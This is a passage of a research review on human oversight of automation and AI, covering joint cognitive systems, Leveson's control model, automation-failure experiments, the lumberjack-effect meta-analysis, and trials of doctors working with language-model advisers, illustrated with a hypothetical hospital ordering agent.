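In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that engineers study a person and a machine as one "joint cognitive system". Hollnagel and Dekker's *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) quotes a definition of a cognitive system as one that pursues goals, plans with knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and can change its plans. A designer who takes this view asks whether the person and the machine together stay in control when conditions change, which testing them separately can't show. The University of Queensland's *Mining Automation Human Systems Integration* similarly advises mining companies that a technical focus is necessary but not sufficient, because gains in safety and productivity depend on the joint system.

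A joint system's specification may leave out much of what keeps the system working. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of operating theatres that had new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, technicians had to connect the sensors, label the channels and rearrange the display so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. Hollnagel and Dekker call work as designers picture it "work-as-imagined" and what people actually do "work-as-done". Doctors might learn to give the agent a standard set of extra instructions before each round. An evaluation without those instructions would not test the system as the ward uses it.

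Hollnagel and Dekker also explain how ordinary software forces its users to behave like machines. Users must choose from a fixed set of inputs, and if they enter anything else, the software either does nothing or does something its designers did not intend. A language model accepts almost any sentence, so the agent will seldom fail to process a doctor's request and is more likely to give a sensible answer to a question the doctor didn't ask.

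### Interdependence analysis

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues argued in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) that participants in joint work must be able to predict one another's attitudes and actions. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed a method for designing robots as teammates. The analyst breaks a task into steps and asks whether each party can do a step alone, could do it more reliably with help, needs help to do it, or can't do it at all.

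IHMC, the Florida institute where several of these researchers worked, distinguishes required dependencies from opportunistic ones (IHMC, 2017). The doctor's dependency on the agent is required, because she can't judge its orders without knowing which notes it read. A nurse who knows that a low reading came from a loose sensor could improve the agent's advice, but the agent will produce advice without her, so its dependency on her is opportunistic. A designer who looks only at the doctor's approval screen may never give the nurse a way to report the loose sensor.

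To support such dependencies, designers following *Coactive Design* make sure that each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. An unannounced update to the agent's model could make the agent harder to predict, even though the doctor could still observe it through its activity log and direct it by rejecting its orders.

The method grew out of work with people and robots. It becomes laborious in an organisation, because even six parties form 15 possible pairs. The method also gives little help in identifying who has the authority to change a dependency that works badly, which may be hospital management or the supplier.

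### Safety as control and feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, dealt with authority directly in an accident model she published in 2004. Building on Rasmussen's later work on risk, she treated safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation limits what the level below may do, and needs feedback on whether those limits hold. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a picture of the process it controls. An accident can happen because that picture is wrong, or because an instruction is missing, unsafe or late, even when every component works as its designers intended. Controls can also weaken gradually. If doctors review orders for months and find nothing wrong, the managers of a busy ward will be tempted to give them less time for reviews.

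The control structure for the hospital agent runs from the supplier through hospital management, the ward and the doctor to the agent and the patient. If the hospital installs the agent without adding new reporting, each link has a control but lacks some of the feedback it needs.

| Link | Control | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier to hospital management | Provides the agent, its updates and instructions for use | Which orders doctors rejected, and which errors harmed patients |
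| Hospital management to ward | Sets staffing, permitted uses and the rule that a doctor must review each order | How much time doctors have for the review and what they check |
| Ward to doctor | Assigns patients, shifts and responsibility for signing | Which errors doctors caught and corrected without telling anyone |
| Doctor to agent | Sets the task and approves or rejects orders | Which notes the agent left out, and whether its behaviour has changed |
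| Agent to patient | Influences treatment through the orders that doctors sign | How patients look at the bedside, and what happened to those the agent failed to flag |

The supplier can also update the agent's model without going through anyone at the hospital. Suppose that after an update the agent summarises long records more briefly. It omits a note from a patient's first day in hospital about a severe reaction to penicillin, which nobody entered in the allergy field. The doctor believes the summary covers the whole stay, as it did last month, and signs an order for a related antibiotic.

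An investigator using Leveson's model would ask why the order looked safe to the doctor, instead of just blaming her for not opening the notes. Her understanding of the agent was right until the update, and she received nothing afterwards that would have corrected it. Other doctors had noticed that the summaries were shorter but had nowhere to report it. Management knew that doctors were signing 98% of the agent's orders and took this as a sign of quality. The supplier had received no reports from this hospital of omissions, so it had no reason to look for any.

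If doctors sign 98% of an agent's proposals, the agent may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped reading. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, a preprint from the company CataX AI, examined this ambiguity with a model of two reviewers. In one example, the records of agreement looked the same whether the reviewers shared an error or one had copied the other, but asking them to judge without seeing each other's answers affected the two situations differently. The hospital could try this by having doctors assess a sample of patients before they see the agent's proposals.

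Wang also points out that a review rule determines which failures become visible. If the hospital audits only signed orders, the audit will miss patients for whom the agent should have proposed something but didn't. Adding feedback to the control structure won't help much if it all comes from the same cases. Someone also needs the time to read the reports and the authority to act on them.

### Extensions to AI

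AI researchers have paid more attention to the individual user than to the organisation. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) examines human-in-the-loop autonomy, its term for work that builds human behaviour into the control of robots and other physical systems. It says that human-centred research in this field "focuses on localized one-to-one interactions", while research on wider interactions was still mainly technical. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point, using self-driving cars as an example. Researchers model how a car merges in front of another driver, but the effect of many such cars on traffic, including the extra journeys they encourage, needs deeper study. The two papers share four authors and neither counts studies to support the claim, so together they offer one informed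 judgement, made before language-model agents were in common use.

In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that research on human-centred AI has a similar gap, since it mainly concerns the individual user and mostly neglects the organisation. He sees a recent framework by Xu and Gao as an exception. From two case studies he derives ten patterns for organising work around predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when equipment will need attention. Specialists interpret the AI's output together, adapt the workflow and refine the rules, which Herrmann calls keeping the organisation in the loop. On the ward, doctors, nurses and pharmacists might meet every week to review the orders that doctors rejected. They would then hear about the shorter summaries that each doctor had noticed separately.

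Herrmann stresses that a management rule takes effect only as far as staff make it part of their everyday practice. A policy that doctors must review every order is therefore poor evidence that they do. He also says organisations can either restrict themselves to AI of proven reliability or use less reliable AI under strict human oversight. He sees the second option as a way for people to keep using and developing their skills. Bainbridge's and Endsley's work gives reasons for caution, since people find strict oversight hard to sustain. Herrmann's patterns show the range of possible arrangements, and he doesn't present them as best practice.

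Organisations can also waste an AI system's speed by leaving the rest of the work unchanged. In Wang's example, a software team can draft four changes a day, review five and integrate nine. Doubling drafting capacity raises output only from four to five, because review becomes the bottleneck. If the team also raises review capacity to eight, output reaches eight. The calculation leaves out rework and errors, but it shows how a large gain in an individual's speed can add little to the organisation's output.

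Under one decision rule in Wang's simulations, teams that kept all their past evidence gained about 6% in net value per task while conditions stayed stable, but the old evidence slowed their adaptation when a different workflow became the best one. An update to the hospital's agent might cause such a change, and two years of reassuring records could then slow the hospital's response. The size of this effect in a real organisation is unknown, because the simulated results depend on the costs and error rates that Wang chose.

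### Description and prediction

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that levels of automation do not predict performance, and the same objection applies to the organisational methods. Cognitive work analysis can show that nurses may lose a way of noticing deterioration, but not how many patients will be harmed as a result. Leveson's model also has a problem with hindsight, because almost any organisation lacks some feedback, including those with excellent safety records. Finding a gap after an accident therefore doesn't show that the gap caused it. A fairer test would be to draw the control structures of many wards in advance and then compare their uncorrected errors. If wards with more missing feedback had no more of these errors than the others, the number of gaps would be a poor guide to risk.

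Researchers in this tradition have tested their predictions at least once. Trist and colleagues expected the shared team to do better than the separate groups, and the more flexible of two shared teams to do better than the other. Both predictions held, but the comparisons involved very few teams.

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human factors as a whole treats variation in how people work as a defect to be removed through training, procedures, design or automation. In their view, systems function only because people adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee. Breaking a procedure can be safer than following it in a situation its writers never imagined. They also cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. The pilots did not know about the software that pushed the nose down, so they could not prepare for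 it.

If work-as-done always differs from work-as-imagined, nobody could forecast exactly how a particular ward will use its agent, but a forecast can be useful without being exact. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones, and an experimenter may find that people miss more faults under one design than another without knowing who will miss them.

Defenders of human factors can also answer that the discipline never saw people only as a source of error. Even Fitts's list credited people with improvisation and judgement. Some variation is also harmful. A nurse may save a patient by improvising when a monitor breaks, but improvising a dose may kill the patient. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variability "within acceptable limits", but they give designers little help in finding those limits.

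Users of cognitive work analysis and Leveson's method can reply that they aim to find problems early enough to change the design, and that they should be judged on whether they do. A hospital could test this by having two groups of staff predict problems before it installs the agent. One group could draw the control structure, the other could use the hospital's ordinary risk checklist, and each could list the problems it expected. After six months, the hospital could count how many of each group's problems had occurred and how many problems neither group had foreseen.

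## Experiments with classical automation in laboratories and simulators

Good automation seldom fails, which makes it hard to test in a real workplace whether people miss more faults with one design than with another. A hospital might wait months for its risk score to fail in a way researchers could learn from. In a simulator, researchers can make the automation fail at a chosen minute, for many participants, without harming anyone. Much of the evidence for and against the theories of Bainbridge and Endsley therefore comes from simulated work.

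### A simulated job and a planned failure

In a typical experiment, participants learn a simulated job, such as flying an aircraft or running a plant, and do it with automation that works long enough for them to get used to it. Then the automation stops, misses a fault or gives a wrong diagnosis. Researchers record how many participants notice, how quickly they react and how well they do the job by hand. To measure situation awareness, researchers may pause the simulation and ask participants what the instruments were showing. To measure workload, they use questionnaires or add a small second task, which people tend to do worse when the main job takes more of their attention.

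Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used this design with 56 engineering students and a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Software kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until one of nine faults occurred, such as a leaking valve. The student then had to identify the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. One group worked without help. The other groups had an aid that gave a diagnosis, an aid that also listed the necessary actions, or an aid that carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could see who checked a diagnosis before accepting it.

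The aids improved performance and reduced workload by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. When the aid broke down, only the students who had used the most automated version had trouble going back to manual work. But students using any of the three aids checked too little and followed wrong diagnoses, and the degree of automation made no difference to this. A hospital that limited its agent to diagnosis might therefore protect its doctors' ability to take over without making them any better at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

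In a second experiment, the team examined why people follow wrong advice. Some participants didn't check all the relevant readings, and some discounted a reading that contradicted the aid. Others looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in, so they would wrongly appear careful in a log of what people opened. One failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of correct advice did.

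Manzey and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments with a similar task, in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. This wide range is a reason not to use either percentage to predict behaviour in a real workplace. People who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked, which suggests that training should include some failures.

### Busy people and passive people

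Researchers first measured the effects of complacency on performance in the early 1990s. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

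After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. This suggests that people neglected the routine because they had other work, not because they couldn't monitor it. The sessions lasted only half an hour, so they couldn't show whether people would still monitor well after several hours with nothing else to do. The main comparison was between constant and variable reliability, so it only indirectly tests Endsley's claim that people supervise more reliable machines less well.

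A nurse on a ward almost always has other work to do. The result implies that the hospital should test her response to the risk score while she also has drugs to give and relatives to talk to. A test in a quiet room would probably make her look more vigilant than she is on the ward.

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied what happens to people's understanding when a machine makes their decisions. Participants did a navigation task with different amounts of control over the decisions. They used an expert system, a program that gives advice by following rules its developers wrote. When the system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they'd had. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from processing information actively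 to receiving it passively.

If staff miss failures because they are busy, the hospital can give them fewer competing tasks. But if the cause is passivity, extra time won't help much unless staff also make some of the decisions themselves.

### Eighteen experiments together

In a 2020 paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended Wickens's lumberjack effect, in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine performance but makes failures worse. The main evidence for the effect is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of separate studies, that most of the same researchers published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

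Few of the original reports gave the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Suppose people solve 60 problems with a low degree of automation, 80 with a medium degree and 70 with a high one. The condition with more automation has the better result in two of the three pairs and the worse result in one. Tau is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (2 − 1)/3, or about .33. A tau of 1 means that every increase in automation improved the result, and −1 that every increase worsened it. Ties require a small adjustment.

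The researchers averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | Direction in individual experiments | Published p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | 12 rose, 3 showed no change, 1 fell | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | 1 rose, 3 showed practically no change, 5 fell | .031 |
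| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | 2 rose, 4 showed no change, 5 fell | .049 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −.242 | 2 rose, 4 showed no change, 6 fell | .056 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the true average were zero. A one-tailed test counts only results in the direction the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value. That is defensible if they would treat an opposite effect as no effect, but designers would want to know if more automation improved awareness. With two-tailed tests, the p-values would be about .001 for routine performance, .06 for the return to manual work and .10 for situation awareness. Only the benefit for routine performance would pass the usual threshold of .05.

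The workload result is weaker than the meta-analysis reports. Its test statistic of −1.284 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about .11, not the published .056.

Tau also measures how consistently the results point in one direction, not how large the effects are. A designer can't tell from a value of −.337 whether people took two seconds longer to recover or two minutes. The researchers counted every statistically non-significant difference as a tie, so they could have missed real effects in small experiments. They may therefore have underestimated some of the trends.

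The experiments behind the averages also disagree to some extent. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with a dynamic control task, higher degrees of automation tended to go with better situation awareness and higher workload, the reverse of the predicted pattern. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and those in another were air force personnel new to the task.

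The researchers also looked for a point at which the harm from automation increases sharply. In the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a return to manual work. They proposed a critical boundary between analysis and action selection. Their explanation was that people remember better what they have produced themselves, so someone who chooses each action also keeps track of the situation.

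On the ward, the risk score is on one side of this boundary and the agent, which proposes orders, is on the other. But the evidence for the boundary is weak. The researchers identified it after seeing the data, and only two of the six experiments, both from the same Berlin laboratory, measured the return to manual work. In one of these, the life-support experiment, students showed a measurable loss only when the aid carried out the actions. Those whose aid merely recommended actions showed none, although their aid was also past the supposed boundary. A designer can conclude from the meta-analysis that more automation probably does some harm when it fails, but the analysis doesn't establish the exact stage at which the harm becomes serious.

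### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether the trade-off holds for professionals in complex jobs. Licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant followed step-by-step procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation didn't reduce the crews' workload or worsen their performance when something failed. Their situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, although the researchers had expected the opposite based on the meta-analysis.

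Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the support system never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the computerised procedures went on working. An aid designed for managing faults might well help a crew in that situation, and a more sophisticated one might help more. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives wrong instructions.

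They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. Eight crews worked in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled the failure. The situation-awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

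The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation of the data, Jamieson and Skraaning report that the degree of automation significantly affected how much difficulty operators said they had in staying in control of the procedure. They gave more weight to finding no effect on measured performance. Wickens and colleagues thought this unfairly discounted the ratings, which were the only measure that came from asking operators directly about the problem. But ratings can be wrong, especially when people judge their own awareness.

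The presentation also describes an earlier experiment with automated procedures. Participants worked more efficiently with more automation, and the experiment found no loss of awareness or of performance during failures. But most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the computerised procedures. The published statistics are consistent with a sample of only six people, so the experiment is very weak evidence that automation caused no such loss.

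Jamieson and Skraaning had also looked for out-of-the-loop problems in a 2009 experiment, in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and operators helped when it failed. Experts identified 17 events in which the operators had probably lost track, and examined each one. The researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The experiment also varied the displays, the staffing and the difficulty of the scenarios, so it did not isolate the effect of automation.

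The meta-analysis also included studies in other professions. Five of the six experiments classified as complex work measured situation awareness, and none of the five found a loss with more automation. The list of studies includes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with airline pilots, but records only that automation improved routine performance. The pilots had to respond to ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues report that when the information was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater with the more automated aid. This is the lumberjack effect, observed in professional pilots in a full-scale simulator. The list omits it because the meta-analysis had no separate category for performance after wrong advice.

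The nuclear results therefore give reason to doubt that more automation always reduces awareness, but they don't refute the trade-off. They also show how little evidence about experts the meta-analysis contained. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the meta-analysis applies to complex work. Showing that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, takes far more data than either side has. Researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then recruit enough crews to rule out a loss of that size.

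### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson took up the main objection. They argued that the field had never properly explained what an automation failure was, so nobody could say which failures were suitable for testing the theory. A definition that is too narrow excludes events that matter in practice, such as three aviation events they described, while one that is too broad leaves a theory about failures without clear predictions. They proposed an initial taxonomy of automation failures and of related difficulties for operators. Fifteen commentaries responded to the article or took it as a starting point.

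The ward example shows how much the definition matters. Each row of the following table describes a problem that occurs while automation is in use, and staff need a different skill to deal with each one.

| What goes wrong | Example on the ward | Work that deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| The automation stops | The agent goes offline and the doctor has to read the whole record | The return-to-manual tests of Manzey and colleagues |
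| The automation misses a problem | The risk score doesn't flag a patient who is bleeding | The flight simulation of Parasuraman and colleagues |
| The automation gives wrong advice | The agent proposes a drug to which the patient is allergic | Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment |
| Something else fails while the automation works | An infusion pump breaks while the agent summarises the record correctly | The control-room study of Jamieson and Skraaning |
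| The automation works as designed, but people misunderstand what it is doing | The agent stops monitoring when a patient changes ward, and the nurse thinks it is still watching | The commentary *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) |

Wickens and colleagues would count only the first three rows as tests of the lumberjack effect. That is reasonable for testing their theory, which attributes the effect to people depending on a machine that then fails. But a hospital has to prepare for all five. It would be wrong to read the nuclear study as evidence that staff can cope when the agent is wrong, or the meta-analysis as evidence that an agent makes staff worse at handling a broken pump.

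The last row comes from a commentary that uses aviation examples in which the crew had an incomplete picture of what the autopilot was doing, even though it was working as its engineers intended. On this view, the main job of human factors is to specify how the display shows the automation's state and behaviour. A better display might show the doctor which readings a diagnosis depends on, though it would not correct a wrong diagnosis.

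In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain that Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy groups events by the visible symptoms of design problems, so that trainers can build scenarios from them. They add a classification based on Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge. A pilot can correct a small deviation by practised skill and handle a familiar fault by following a rule, but must reason through a new fault from knowledge of how the aircraft works. Two failures with the same symptom may therefore need different training.

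Other commentators questioned whether a failure belongs to the automation. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places it in a system of several people and machines, and notes that autonomy complicates this further. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the concept becomes less useful as researchers widen the boundary of the system, and recommends using more than one definition. For instance, when the ward's agent left out the note about penicillin after an update, an engineer could call it a failure of the model, while the hospital could call it a failure to pass on a warning. An experimenter still has to choose one event to simulate, but should state which it is and not generalise the results to the others.

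### Showing operators what the automation is doing

The commentary on interface failures implies that operators would do better if they could see more of the automation's workings. Researchers in nuclear power have examined this idea, which they call transparency. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out that the word has two opposite meanings. In human factors, transparent automation lets operators see its goals, activities and limits. In fields such as computer networking, a transparent system works so smoothly that users don't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues interpret the Boeing 737 MAX's software as transparent in the second sense, because its developers designed it to operate without the pilots' attention. They suggest the word "apparency" for the first sense.

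The distinction matters for plants that plan to introduce computerised support. One such system diagnoses faults quickly and recommends responses, but the operators carry out the actions. Skraaning and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the system's logic the operators need to understand.

The best-known framework for deciding what to show is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues developed for military use. It arranges the information into levels, and if the model is right, people's performance and situation awareness should improve as a display adds levels. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests and found that performance improved in some but not in others. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Trust rose convincingly in some experiments, but more trust is useful only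 if the machine is trustworthy.

The results are mixed partly because designers implemented the model differently. They sometimes put the same information at different levels, so a disappointing result might reflect a bad display rather than a bad theory. All the tests concerned military decision aids, which limits what a nuclear plant or a hospital can learn from them. For now, a designer can't assume that a fuller explanation will make people better at catching errors.

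### Drivers who watch the car

Many people now supervise automation on ordinary roads, so researchers can compare simulator studies with real driving. Partly automated cars control steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

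One analysis found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. The average difference was 0.039 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.076 to 0.154, so any overall effect is probably small. This weakens the case for automation as a way to reduce workload, at least when people still have to supervise it. The work of monitoring the car may replace the work of driving it.

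Whether automation seems to raise or lower drivers' workload depends partly on how researchers measure it. In tests of how quickly drivers respond to a signal, workload appeared slightly higher with automation. Drivers tended to rate their workload higher when driving manually, but the difference was clear only when they also had a second task. A slow response to the signal can mean that a driver is overloaded or disengaged, so the response test alone isn't enough to tell whether automation raises workload. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the workload studies, meaning that researchers may have left some non-significant results unpublished.

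The automation had a clearer effect on where drivers looked. When it was on, they looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation, and there was no sign of publication bias. This is consistent with the complacency experiments, in which people shifted their attention to other tasks.

In simulators, drivers engaged in activities such as using a phone much more with the automation on, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. On real roads, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation and not significant. Only three of the ten experiments on this question used simulators, but the result suggests that people may take risks in a simulator that they avoid when they could be hurt. A doctor in a simulated ward might likewise sign an order that she would check for a real patient.

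### From planned failures to AI systems

Designers of AI can learn most from these experiments when the effect comes from the person using the machine and doesn't depend on how the machine got its behaviour. A nurse with six other tasks has little attention left for a risk score, whether engineers wrote its formula or a model learned it. Researchers assign the aids at random, so a difference in errors between the groups is probably due to the aid. A hospital could use the same method to compare an agent that proposes orders with one that only summarises the record, planting the same error in both.

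Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, give a reason to expect similar effects from AI, though it is an argument rather than an experimental result. They argue that AI decision-support tools often automate the analysis unintentionally, which leaves the decision-maker as a passive supervisor. If so, an agent that officially only advises could have the effects of a higher degree of automation.

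The numbers from the older experiments transfer much less well. The students with the life-support system could confirm most diagnoses from two to four readings, and the system had only nine possible faults. A doctor checking the agent's paragraph may have to read weeks of notes, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it can be wrong. A researcher can plant only errors that someone has thought of. Doctors who catch a wrong dose in a simulator may still miss a note that the agent left out.

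Failures are also much more frequent in an experiment than on a good ward. A participant may encounter one within an hour, while a doctor may sign hundreds of sound orders before encountering one. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't measure how much diagnostic skill doctors lose over two years of working with an agent, or how they react when the supplier changes its model in the third month.

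Making failures rarer in the simulator requires more participants, because each person can be surprised by a first failure only once, and Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes how people behave afterwards. Suppose that 20% of doctors overlook the first planted error with one design and 40% with another. A researcher would need about 80 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard two-tailed test.

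## Experiments with machine-learning advisers and generative AI

Several teams have run trials in which doctors receive advice from a language model, some of it wrong. Others have tested people working with image classifiers and writing assistants. The results show which findings from older automation research also hold for machine-learning systems. These systems can often do the whole task, so researchers can also compare a person using the system with the system alone.

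### Two yardsticks

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured two effects. "Human augmentation" means that people do better with the AI than without it. "Human-AI synergy" means that the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose nurses spot 70% of deteriorating patients unaided and 80% with a risk score. That is augmentation, but if the score alone would have spotted 85%, there is no synergy.

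Each result is a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it. People with AI did worse, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

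When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, although they didn't test this.

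The kind of task mattered too. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant, but the gain for creating was not (−0.09 to 0.48), and it came from only 34 of the 370 comparisons. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person's was final. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance. On the ward, drafting a discharge letter with the agent is a creation task, while signing or rejecting its orders is a decision, so good results with letters would be little evidence of good results with orders.

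Synergy isn't always the right goal. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy. A hospital that must have a doctor sign each order can't choose the AI alone, so it may reasonably ask only whether the AI helps the doctor. But if the doctor's review is meant to make the orders safer, the hospital needs evidence that the doctor and AI together do better than the AI alone, at least on the errors that could seriously hurt someone.

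### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative, so its averages describe past systems and are not a guide to current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set.

| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis, generative AI only |
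|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The estimated shortfall in the bottom row is larger in 2026, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone. When the researchers removed eight outliers, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign of publication bias.

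AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, and a model from a different developer checked another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different developers may make the same mistakes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that their developers have since replaced.

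The 2026 results also complicate the contrast between deciding and creating. People gained most from AI when it was better than they were, and this was mainly the case in decision tasks. This finding about augmentation is compatible with the 2024 result about synergy, because an AI that is much better than its users can help them a great deal and still do better alone.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better on both measures when each handled a different part of the task. This fits the old idea of function allocation. It doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

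Trials with doctors show that access to an AI adviser may help little, even when the model does the task well by itself. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned doctors to use either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The figures here come from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

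Later results are somewhat better for doctors working with AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a second trial by the same group found that GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about managing patients, though they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The paper also describes two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with language models did better on several measures of diagnosis than clinicians without them. The size of the benefit varied with the model, type of case and study design, and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

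### Wrong advice

Averages like these combine the effects of good and bad advice. To measure the effect of bad advice alone, an experimenter has to control when the AI is wrong, as Manzey and colleagues did with their life-support system.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o if they wished. Half the doctors received the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. After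 statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7).

That figure probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who reads it. It averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the other cases were unaffected, the loss on those three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model at all.

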